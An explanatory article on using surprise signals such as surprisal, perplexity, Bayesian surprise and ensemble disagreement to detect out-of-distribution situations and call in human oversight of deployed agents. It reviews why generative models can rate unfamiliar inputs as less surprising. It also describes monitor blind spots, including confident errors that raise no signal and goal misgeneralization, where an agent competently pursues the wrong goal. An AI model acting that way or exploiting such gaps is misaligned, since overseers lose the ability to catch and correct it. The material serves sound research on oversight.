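# Can surprise-based signals reliably detect out-of-distribution situations in deployed agents?

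## What do surprise, "out of distribution" and "needs oversight" mean?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of actions, observing the result of each before choosing the next. Examples include a warehouse robot and a language model that reads a company's mail and pays its invoices. Developers train agents on limited data, so deployed agents meet situations that their training did not cover. These situations are called out of distribution (OOD) because they come from a different distribution than the training data. One proposal for keeping agents safe in them is to use the agent's own surprise as an alarm. The agent works alone while events go roughly as its model predicts, and it pauses and hands over to a person when they don't.

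The idea dates back to at least 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda for the field, argued that a system should detect when its training data do not cover its situation. It named asking humans as a natural response, but warned that a system may not know what to ask in a complex task and may have no time to ask in an emergency. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) applied the proposal to agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). It assumes that the world will always differ from training in some way, so the agent should learn to recognise unfamiliar situations, refuse to act in them and request help.

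### Why not check every step?

A person could instead approve each action, but this takes a lot of time. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each check takes ten seconds, checking one agent takes almost three hours a day, and checking three takes a full working day.

People who are asked for approval many times also stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the permission system of the company's coding agent, calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. It also describes a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, in which the text of one prompt per session was changed to a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5%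 after 50 or more prompts.

These figures call for some caution because Anthropic published them to justify a change to its product, and the testers weren't risking their own code. The decline within a session is harder to dismiss. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, against 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people do pay attention when the question is rare and substantial. That is the best argument for letting the agent decide when to ask. Agents already do this to some extent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that the agent pauses for clarification more often than humans interrupt it.

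Surprise is only one possible trigger for a pause. Anthropic's replacement for manual approval is a classifier that detects actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

### Measures of surprise

Surprise in this literature is a number, and researchers disagree about which number. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, count 18 definitions. The simplest is surprisal, also called Shannon surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to what then happened:

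$$S(y \mid x) = -\log_2 p(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the information given to the model beforehand, such as the current state and the chosen action, and $y$ is the outcome. An outcome with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1024 has 10 bits.

Language models predict text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the usual summary of their surprise over a passage of $N$ tokens is perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal:

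$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i}$$

If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, their surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. The mean is 2.25 bits, so the perplexity is $2^{2.25}$, or about 4.8. The model predicts these tokens about as well as if it were choosing among five equally likely options at each step.

Entropy is the surprisal a model should expect before it sees the outcome:

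$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

The same four numbers illustrate how entropy differs from perplexity. If 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 are the probabilities of four candidates for a single next token, the entropy is 1.75 bits whichever candidate turns up, whereas surprisal can be calculated only for a particular outcome.

Robots and other control agents deal in continuous quantities such as position and speed, where it is more natural to measure prediction error, the distance between the predicted next state $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ and the observed one:

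$$e_t = \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

If the model assumes Gaussian noise of fixed variance $\sigma^2$, surprisal (in natural logarithms) is $e_t/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, so $e_t$ and surprisal rank outcomes in the same order. The factor $1/\sigma^2$ is the precision, which is central to predictive-processing theories of attention. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for detectors on reinforcement-learning agents, uses a variant that samples many predictions from a probabilistic model and keeps the smallest error, so an outcome scores high only if all the predictions were far from it.

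Bayesian surprise measures something else, namely how far an observation $o$ moves the model's beliefs about some unknown $\theta$. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between the beliefs after and before the observation:

$$B(o) = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid o)\,\log_2 \frac{p(\theta \mid o)}{p(\theta)}$$

Modirshanechi and colleagues take the divergence in the opposite direction, so values from different papers may not be comparable. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, explain the need for Bayesian surprise with a dartboard on which every spot is equally likely to be hit. With 1,024 spots, each throw carries 10 bits of surprisal, but someone who already knows the spots are equally likely learns nothing about the board from a throw, so the Bayesian surprise is zero.

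An identity in *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* makes the relation exact. Surprisal is the sum of Bayesian surprise and a remainder, which is how improbable the observation still looks, on average, under the updated beliefs:

$$-\log_2 p(o) = B(o) + \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid o)\,[-\log_2 p(o \mid \theta)]$$

In the dartboard example, the remainder makes up all of the surprisal. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* discusses an example from Itti and Baldi, static on a television screen, in which the balance shifts over time. The first burst changes the viewer's beliefs about what is on, but after a while each new frame is as improbable as the last and changes nothing. An agent that reads server logs full of random identifiers faces much the same situation. Bayesian surprise has its own weakness, which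 Wang and colleagues call stubbornness. After a great deal of data, a single odd observation barely changes the beliefs, even if it is important.

Ensemble disagreement requires several models trained for the same task. In the version that Mittag and colleagues use, each of $M$ models predicts the next state, and the score is the spread of the predictions around their mean $\bar{s}_{t+1}$:

$$d_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert \hat{s}^{(m)}_{t+1} - \bar{s}_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

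The formula does not use the observed state, so an agent can compute the score before it acts. Ideally, the models agree where they had plenty of data and disagree where they had little, so that their spread tracks epistemic uncertainty (the part more data would remove) and excludes aleatoric uncertainty (the randomness of the world). Mittag and colleagues treat the spread as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty and warn against reading it as a calibrated probability.

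### Surprise at the world and doubt about the next action

Two quantities that often go by the name of "uncertainty" need separate treatment. One is surprise at an observation, $-\log p(o_{t+1} \mid \text{history}, a_t)$, which concerns what the world did. The other is the entropy of the agent's policy, the probabilities $\pi(a \mid \text{history})$ with which it chooses among its possible actions:

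$$H_\pi = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid \text{history})\log_2 \pi(a \mid \text{history})$$

An agent's surprise at an input and its doubt about what to do next can easily occur separately. A coding agent may receive an error message it had given almost no probability and still be nearly certain that it should retry. The same agent may read an ordinary customer request and split its probability evenly between granting a refund and refusing it, which is 1 bit of doubt with hardly any surprise. In a language-model agent, both quantities come from the same token probabilities, so they are easy to confuse. Perplexity over a tool's output measures the agent's surprise at the world, while perplexity over text the agent has just written mostly measures how undecided it was about its own words.

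### What can change between training and deployment

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes, but the relationship between inputs and correct outputs, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. A robust system should cope with much of this shift. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) points out that it is therefore controversial whether a detector should flag covariate shift at all, since doing so can produce a great many false alarms.

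Semantic shift occurs when a system encounters new kinds of things, for which its existing set of answers may not include the right one. For example, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs might be given a picture of a frog, or a car built for European roads might encounter a Chinese traffic sign.

When the dynamics change, the same action in the same state starts to have different results, so $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ changes. For example, the "archive" button in an office program might start deleting items. Every screen the agent sees may still look normal, in which case a detector that scores one screen at a time can't detect the change. It has to compare what happened after the click with what should have happened. Mittag and colleagues add that an agent's actions, unlike an image classifier's outputs, help determine its next inputs, so one mistake can lead it into unfamiliar situations.

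None of these categories has a sharp boundary. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested a classifier on a set of photographs that were brightened in steps. Its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. The photographs became out of distribution at some point, but the data don't determine which one.

Novelty and surprise are also different. In *Novelty or Surprise?*, Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) call something novel if it has never been encountered before and surprising if it contradicts an expectation. A server that fails to restart after a hundred successful restarts is surprising even to an agent that has seen the error before. Conversely, generative models can assign lower surprisal to new kinds of image than to familiar ones.

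### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

All of these measures produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. Suppose three situations that call for an alarm score 9, 6 and 3, and four normal ones score 7, 4, 2 and 1. With a threshold of 5, the detector catches two of the three and wrongly flags one of the four normal situations, a false-alarm rate of 25%. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 catches all three but doubles the false-alarm rate to 50%. Raising it to 8 eliminates false alarms but misses two of the three.

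AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the ranking without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. There are twelve such pairs here. The positive case with a score of 9 ranks above all four negatives, the one with 6 ranks above three, and the one with 3 ranks above two, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that positive cases tend to score below negative ones.

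A detector with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable, because normal steps vastly outnumber the others. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an agent that takes 1,000 ordinary actions a day interrupts its supervisor needlessly ten times a day. At 25%, it does so 250 times, which brings back approval fatigue. Mittag and colleagues set the threshold for their prediction-error detector at the highest score seen on held-out normal data, which keeps false alarms rare at some risk of missing mild problems. They also measure delay, which AUROC ignores but which matters because an alarm is little help if the files have already been deleted.

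### When a situation needs oversight

A situation needs oversight if a human check would change the outcome enough to be worth its cost. As a rough inequality,

$$p \cdot q \cdot L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the agent is about to do the wrong thing, $q$ the chance that the reviewer notices and corrects it, $L$ the loss this would prevent and $c$ the cost of the check. Surprise bears at most on $p$. It carries no information about $L$, and frequent alarms push $q$ down: on Anthropic's figures, a check late in a long session is worth less than a third of an early one.

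Surprise and the need for oversight can therefore occur in any combination. The table takes an agent that pays a company's invoices.

| | Needs oversight | Does not need oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Surprising** | A long-standing supplier's invoice gives a new bank account in another country. | A supplier has redesigned its invoice. Every field has moved, but the amount and account are right. |
| **Not surprising** | An invoice looks like hundreds before it, but the company paid it last week under another reference number. | The monthly phone bill arrives for the usual amount. |

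An alarm based on surprise gives the right result in the top-left and bottom-right cells. The redesigned invoice triggers a false alarm. The duplicate invoice is more worrying, because the agent pays it with full confidence and no signal rises. Goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training, can fall into the same cell as the duplicate.

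Guérin and colleagues measured this gap for image classifiers. They argued that a monitor should reject the inputs a model gets wrong, whether or not those inputs resemble the training data, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard. Guérin's team simulated a perfect OOD detector across 27 datasets and two network designs, using the labels to flag every unfamiliar image and no familiar one. In most of the tests with new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, and the errors it missed were all on familiar images. It missed more under covariate shift, where it also rejected many images that the classifier got right. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which studies runway detection for landing aircraft, repeats the conclusion that OOD detection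 is at best a rough proxy for model error.

For a deployed agent, the 7% is probably optimistic, because the share depends on how often unfamiliar inputs occur. If 100 of an agent's 10,000 steps are unfamiliar and it gets all of those wrong, along with 2% of the other 9,900, it makes 298 errors. A perfect detector of unfamiliarity would catch 100 of them. Its AUROC would be 1.0 for detecting unfamiliar steps and about 0.67 for detecting errors.

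## Why do generative models find some unfamiliar inputs less surprising than familiar ones?

Surprisal is often a bad detector even of unfamiliar inputs. The idea of using it to detect them is decades old. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, addressed the difficulty of showing that a trained neural network would stay reliable in routine industrial use. He named novel inputs as an important source of errors and proposed measuring their novelty. The usual approach is to train a second model to estimate the probability density $p(x)$ of the training inputs, and to distrust the network wherever that density is low. Researchers call the density a model assigns to an input its likelihood, so a high likelihood means a low surprisal.

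It is reasonable to expect that unfamiliar inputs can be detected by their low density under a generative model. A density has to integrate to one over all possible inputs, so a model that raises it on the training data must lower it elsewhere, presumably on everything unlike that data. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, recall that this strategy long seemed out of reach for images and audio because nobody could learn a good enough density model. By 2018 the models were good enough to try it.

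### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow is a normalizing flow, a network that reversibly transforms each image into a point that should look like a sample from a standard Gaussian. Because the transformation is reversible, the model can compute the image's exact density. They then compared the densities of new CIFAR-10 photographs with those of images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers not used in training.

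They reported surprisal in bits per dimension, which is an image's surprisal divided by the number of values in it (here 32 × 32 pixels × 3 colours, or 3,072). The new CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the SVHN house numbers 2.389. Over a whole image, the unfamiliar house numbers therefore had about 3,300 bits less surprisal than the photographs, the opposite of what a detector needs. Even the training photographs, at 3.386, had higher surprisal than the house numbers. The whole distribution of SVHN scores was shifted toward lower surprisal, so a few odd images did not cause the gap.

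The same thing happened with other pairs of datasets. A Glow trained on FashionMNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing, averaged 2.958 bits on new clothing pictures and 1.833 on MNIST's handwritten digits. House numbers were also less surprising than images from the training domain under models trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) and on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection. Under the ImageNet model, CIFAR-10 photographs were also somewhat less surprising than ImageNet photographs.

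Nalisnick's team also found the reversal in two kinds of model other than flows. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts tokens, and a variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues later found the reversal in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step (*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, 2024). Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left the result almost unchanged, and stopping training early would not have helped, because the gap was present throughout training.

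The problem disappears when the familiar and unfamiliar datasets are swapped. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) measured how well Glow's surprisal separates the two datasets in each pair, training on each in turn.

| Pair | AUROC, trained on the first set | AUROC, trained on the second set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.055 | 0.991 |
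| CelebA, SVHN | 0.064 | 0.999 |
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 0.133 | 0.9996 |

A detector built on a model of house numbers flags photographs of animals as unfamiliar almost every time, but when a detector built on a model of the photographs compares a house number with a photograph, it ranks the house number as more surprising only about one time in eighteen. Any explanation has to account for this asymmetry. It also has to account for the fact that researchers never get house numbers when they draw samples from the CIFAR-10 model, although the model gives house numbers a higher density than anything it does produce.

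### High density and almost no probability

A density is probability per unit of volume, so getting a probability from it requires multiplying by a volume. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, that volume affects the result far more than intuition suggests.

A biased coin shows how an unusual input can be less surprising than a typical one. If the coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a surprisal of 41.5 bits. Any particular sequence with 75 heads and 25 tails has a surprisal of 81.1 bits. But an enormous number of sequences have 75 heads and only one has 100, so 100 heads in a row comes up about three times in ten trillion attempts. Someone who saw it would be right to suspect the coin, but an alarm triggered by high surprisal would not go off.

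The standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions behaves in the same way. Its log-density at a point $x$ is

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2$$

The density is highest at the origin, where the last term is zero. For a random sample, $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is a sum of $d$ squared values that average 1 each, so it is close to $d$. With $d = 3{,}072$, the log-density is therefore about 1,536 nats higher at the origin than at a typical sample (a nat is the unit of surprisal in natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Across samples, the log-density has a standard deviation of only 39 nats.

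Yet samples almost never fall near the origin. Nearly all lie at a distance between 53 and 58 from it, close to $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$. This is because doubling the radius of a ball in this space multiplies its volume by $2^{3072}$, and the added volume outweighs the falling density until a radius of about 55.4. The probability that a sample lands within half that distance of the origin is below $10^{-400}$.

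The thin shell where the samples do fall is the typical set. Formally, it contains the inputs whose surprisal lies within some small $\epsilon$ of the entropy $H$, the average surprisal:

$$\left|-\log p(x) - H\right| \le \epsilon$$

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) conjectured that images of house numbers lie inside the shell where the CIFAR-10 model's samples concentrate, just as the origin of a high-dimensional Gaussian has the highest density but lies inside the shell containing most samples. An all-black image had the highest density of any input they had tried on their FashionMNIST model, yet the model never generated one. If they are right, a detector should flag inputs with unusually low surprisal as well as those with unusually high surprisal, which is the idea behind typicality tests.

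This explains how high density and an absence of samples can go together, but it doesn't by itself explain why house numbers should be in the high-density region. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also object that there is no special reason to use the typical set to define what is normal. In the coin example, one could replace a single sequence with 75 heads in the set with the all-heads sequence. The new set would be just as small and slightly more probable, but it would classify the all-heads sequence as normal and the discarded one as an anomaly. The objection is logically sound, but it seems less damaging for someone designing an alarm, since surprisal far below anything in the training data is still a sign that something has changed.

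### Narrow distributions inside wide ones

A different calculation accounts for the asymmetry. Suppose a model has correctly learned that each value in its data follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_p$. New data arrive with the same mean and standard deviation $\sigma_q$. The average log-density of the new data exceeds that of the familiar data by

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_p[\log p(x)] = \frac{\sigma_p^2 - \sigma_q^2}{2\sigma_p^2}$$

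per dimension. With $\sigma_p = 1$ and $\sigma_q = 0.5$, the new data gain 0.375 nats per dimension, or 1,152 nats over 3,072 dimensions. In the swapped case, with a narrow model and wide data, the new data lose 1.5 nats per dimension. The detector that failed completely in one direction works very well in the other.

Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar effect in real images. They approximated the log-density of a simplified Glow around the average image and found that the difference in log-likelihood between the two datasets depended on their variances. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have similar average images, but the variance of SVHN's pixel values is 11% to 21% smaller, depending on the colour channel, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. In the approximation, this gives SVHN the higher likelihood whatever parameters the model has learned. They called the approximation crude, and it covers only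 flows that stretch space by the same amount everywhere. But it correctly predicted that the likelihood of both datasets would rise when they pulled pixel values towards mid-grey, which shrinks the variance. A robot's surprise signal would presumably also fall as its camera fogged over.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, put the point in a more general form that does not need Gaussians. If data come from a distribution $Q$ and the model is $P_\theta$, the average surprisal is

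$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[-\log p_\theta(x)] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P_\theta) + H[Q]$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how badly the model fits the new data, which is what a detector should respond to. The entropy $H[Q]$ measures how varied the new data are and does not depend on the model. Unfamiliar data with low entropy can therefore have lower surprisal than familiar data with high entropy. In the Gaussian example, the mismatch adds 0.318 nats per dimension to the surprisal of the narrow data, but their lower entropy subtracts 0.693, for a net reduction of 0.375.

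Unfamiliar inputs can have higher likelihoods in almost every individual comparison, not only on average. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show this with Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how often a random quantity strays far from its mean. In the Gaussian example with 3,072 dimensions, the inequality guarantees that the unfamiliar input has the higher likelihood in more than 99.8% of pairs. The small advantages per dimension add up faster than the random variation does, which is one reason the problem is so severe for images.

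### Simple images

Entropy is a property of a whole distribution, but an agent usually has to judge one input at a time. Serrà and colleagues looked for a property of single images to use in place of entropy and settled on complexity, which they measured by the image's file size after lossless compression, such as PNG. They computed likelihoods for a dozen datasets under models trained on CIFAR-10. Images of one constant colour had the highest likelihoods, followed by handwritten characters and digits on empty backgrounds. Traffic signs and varied small photographs had low likelihoods, and random noise had the lowest. Across all the datasets, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was below −0.9.

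The corresponding AUROCs for Glow's surprisal are 1.000 for noise, about 0.6 for traffic signs and faces, 0.083 for house numbers and 0.024 for constant images. The score therefore detects noise reliably, does little better than guessing on traffic signs and faces, and almost always rates constant images as less surprising than familiar ones. If an agent's camera failed and delivered a uniform picture, that picture would be among the least surprising inputs the agent could receive. Serrà's team observe that file size alone would have detected unfamiliar images about as well as the model's likelihood did.

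In a controlled experiment, Serrà and colleagues also averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, from single pixels up to the whole image, and likelihood rose at every step. They attribute the rise to falling complexity. But averaging noise also pulls its values towards mid-grey, so the variance explanation predicts the same rise and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The correlation of −0.9 also needs care, because a sample that runs from blank images to pure static tends to produce a strong correlation. Complexity is probably best treated as a practical stand-in for entropy that works on single images. Serrà and colleagues use it this way in their proposed remedy, which subtracts an image's compressed size from its surprisal.

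### What flows learn about pixels

None of this explains why a network with millions of parameters fails to pick up the obvious difference between a horse and a house number. Kirichenko and colleagues examined the inside of flows to find out. Glow and its predecessor RealNVP consist of coupling layers. Each layer splits the pixels into two groups, leaves one group ($x_{\text{id}}$) as it is, and uses it to transform the other ($x_{\text{change}}$):

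$$y_{\text{change}} = \big(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\big) \cdot e^{s(x_{\text{id}})}$$

A neural network computes the shift $t$ and the scale $s$. Each unit of $s$ adds to the image's log-density, but a large $s$ also magnifies whatever remains after the shift, and large values have low density under the final Gaussian. A large $s$ therefore raises the image's density only when the shift has cancelled the pixel almost exactly, so an image gets a high density if the network can predict one half of its pixels from the other half.

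In the usual design, the two halves alternate like the squares of a checkerboard, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, and neighbouring pixels in almost any picture have similar colours. A flow that Kirichenko's team trained only on images of clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits very well. It had learned to predict pixels from their neighbours, which works for pictures in general and works best on large patches of one colour, which are common in simple images.

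The team then tried to remove this shortcut. When they hid the top or bottom half of the image, the network still reconstructed halves of digits that could not be predicted from the visible half, because earlier layers had encoded information about the hidden half there. Narrowing the network that computes $s$ and $t$ worked better. A flow trained on clothing with this restriction correctly gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing. A similar flow trained on faces improved, but it still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

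Flows trained to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN separated the two cleanly, so lack of capacity was not the obstacle. However, these flows still gave CelebA faces about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. When a flow was instead trained on features extracted by an image classifier, with 1,792 numbers per image rather than 3,072 pixel values, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.06 to 0.73. The features still had more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, so high dimension alone can't explain the failure on raw pixels.

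Just and Ghosal (2019) give some independent support in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*. They found the severe form of the reversal only in models with convolutional networks and coupling layers, which include PixelCNN, RealNVP and Glow, and a milder form in flows built from densely connected networks. The coupling-layer mechanism can't explain every case, because PixelCNN and variational autoencoders have no such layers. The broader idea that likelihood mostly reflects low-level features shared by many datasets has held up better, and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still lists it among the standard explanations.

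If high dimension and correlated neighbours cause the reversal, it should fade in data that have neither. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested this on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns. A simple flow with a likelihood threshold reached an average AUROC of 0.86, the best of the 14 methods they compared, and they found no clear case of the reversal. Their definition is lenient, since it counts a failure only if most of the other methods do noticeably better. On one dataset, the flow scored below 0.5 but didn't count as a failure, because many of the other methods also scored below 0.5. Even so, the contrast with images is large, which suggests that an agent observing a few dozen loosely related measurements is less vulnerable to this problem than one observing a camera feed.

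### Small errors in the model

Zhang and colleagues think the likelihoods are wrong. They argue that no matter how many photographs of animals and vehicles one collected, none would be an SVHN house number. If so, the true density at every house number is zero and its true surprisal is infinite, so a model that gives it a high likelihood has made an error.

A model good enough to generate convincing photographs can still assign lower surprisal to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones, and an example from their paper shows how small the error can be. Suppose the familiar distribution consists of a million equally likely items and the unfamiliar one of 10,000 others. A perfect model gives each familiar item a probability of $10^{-6}$. If 1% of the total probability is instead spread evenly over the unfamiliar items, each of them receives $0.01/10{,}000 = 10^{-6}$, and each familiar item keeps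 $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$. The unfamiliar items are now less surprising, although the model generates one of them only once in a hundred samples. The average surprisal of familiar items has risen from 13.8155 to 13.8255 nats.

Maximum-likelihood training minimizes a model's average surprisal on familiar data. If the model wrongly moves 1% of its probability from familiar data to 10,000 unfamiliar items, that average rises by only about 0.01 nats, so training has little effect on the error. With only 100 unfamiliar items, moving 0.01% raises each item's probability by the same amount, and the average rises by about 0.0001 nats. The usual measure of a model's quality therefore barely changes when the model makes the errors that matter for detection.

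The example requires the unfamiliar set to be much smaller than the familiar one. Zhang's team consider this plausible for images, because there are many more ways to arrange pixels into a texture than into a smooth surface. Kamkari and colleagues develop the point geometrically. For example, a model in three dimensions might place 99.9% of its probability in a flat disc and 0.1% in a thin rod. If the disc is 10,000 times as wide as it is thick, and the rod 10,000 times as long as it is thick, the density at the centre of the rod is about ten times that at the centre of the disc, because the rod's probability occupies far less volume. Simple images resemble the rod in that they vary in fewer independent ways.

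This also explains why the error occurs in only one direction. If the unfamiliar images varied in more ways than the familiar ones, a high density over them would add up to a lot of probability, and the model would generate them. Kamkari's team present their account as complementary to that of Kirichenko and colleagues. The geometry explains how a good model can have high density in a region it never samples from, and the network's inductive biases explain why that region contains images of house numbers.

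### Would a perfect density model still fail?

Most of these explanations are compatible, but they conflict over how a perfect model would behave. Zhang and colleagues hold that its likelihoods would detect unfamiliar data, at least for pairs such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On the entropy account, even a perfect model can assign higher likelihood to simple unfamiliar data than to data from its training distribution. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also start from the gap between the typical set and the high-density region, and hold that a failed likelihood test need not mean the model is badly calibrated.

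The main question is whether the two distributions overlap, meaning that the true distribution of familiar inputs gives some density to the unfamiliar ones. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem assume that they do, but concede that without overlap the divergence term would be infinite for a perfect model and house numbers would look infinitely surprising. Since nobody observes this, they say, poor fit may be part of the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, reply to Zhang's team that any Gaussian noise in the photographs, however slight, makes their density positive everywhere.

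That reply seems weak for this pair of datasets. If the noise had a standard deviation of one brightness level (out of 256), and a house number differed from the nearest possible animal or vehicle photograph by ten levels at each of its 3,072 values, the noise would give the house number a log-density about 150,000 nats lower than the photograph's. Nalisnick's team measured a gap of about 2,300 nats in favour of house numbers. The two distributions would formally overlap, but the house numbers would still be extremely surprising. Model error therefore looks like a necessary part of the explanation for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Zhang and colleagues admit that their assumption of no overlap can't be tested. It is also much less plausible for a deployed agent, whose unusual situations are often rare versions of normal ones.

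Le Lan and Dinh have a stronger argument, which concerns the meaning of density itself. The same information can come in different forms. A temperature can be in degrees or on a logarithmic scale, and an image can be a grid of pixels or a compressed file. If a reversible function $f$ turns one form into another, an anomaly in the first should remain an anomaly in the second. But density changes with the form. In one dimension,

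$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

so density falls where $f$ stretches the scale and rises where $f$ compresses it.

Even a perfect density model can assign a higher density to rare inputs than to common ones, because density depends on the scale used to record them. For example, a sensor's readings might fall between 0 and 1 in 90% of cases and between 1 and 2 in the other 10%, evenly within each range. The densities are 0.9 and 0.1, so a density threshold flags a reading of 1.5 as unusual. If a new scale compresses the upper range to a hundredth of its length and leaves the lower one unchanged, the upper readings still make up 10% of the total, but their density is now $0.1/0.01 = 10$, and the threshold flags the common readings instead. If another scale compresses the lower range to a length of 0.9 and the upper one to a length of 0.1, the density is 1 everywhere, and neither a likelihood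 threshold nor a typicality test can distinguish any reading from any other.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for almost any scores one might assign to the inputs, some reversible change of a single coordinate produces a density equal to those scores. Fixing the overall distribution in advance doesn't help, because in two or more dimensions one can swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal point without changing that distribution. Such changes can come from ordinary image processing. Camera makers tune the response of their sensors, and software rescales and compresses images before a model receives them, but none of these steps was chosen to make density track abnormality.

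Zhang and colleagues answer that a point with zero density keeps zero density on every scale, so the argument doesn't apply where the distributions don't overlap. The argument also applies only to continuous data. Text consists of discrete tokens, and relabeling them doesn't change their probabilities, although Le Lan and Dinh note that the choice of how to divide text into tokens is similarly arbitrary. Whether perplexity predicts a language model's failures has to be tested separately.

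Zhang's team prove that any score computed from a single input, even one based on perfect knowledge of the familiar distribution, will do no better than guessing at telling some unfamiliar distributions from the familiar one. For example, suppose every sample from a two-dimensional Gaussian is moved onto the same diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. Each point keeps its density, so surprisal can't distinguish the line from the original cloud. Le Lan and Dinh likewise conclude that density methods depend on unstated assumptions about what anomalies look like, and that developers should make those assumptions explicit. This is hard to do for a deployed agent, because its developers want the alarm mainly for situations they did not foresee.

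## Can the likelihood score be repaired?

Researchers have repaired the likelihood score for particular kinds of unfamiliar input. From 2019 on, they proposed several corrections, some of which raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers with a model trained on images of animals and vehicles from below 0.1 to above 0.9. But every correction assumes something about what unfamiliar inputs look like and can fail badly when that assumption is wrong, so the assumptions matter more for an agent's alarm than the best scores do.

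### Flagging surprisal that is too low

The typicality test treats unusually low surprisal as a warning sign too. Nalisnick and colleagues designed it for a batch of $M$ inputs. It compares their average surprisal with $\hat{H}$, the average over the training data:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat{H}\right|$$

The threshold was set by drawing many batches of the same size from held-out familiar data and taking the value that 99% of them stayed below. With $M = 1$, the test is applied to a single input.

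For the Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, $\hat{\epsilon}$ for a single input is half the difference between $\lVert x \rVert^2$ and 3,072. Surprisal at the origin is about 39 standard deviations below average, so the test flags the origin, even though an ordinary surprisal alarm would rank it as the most normal point.

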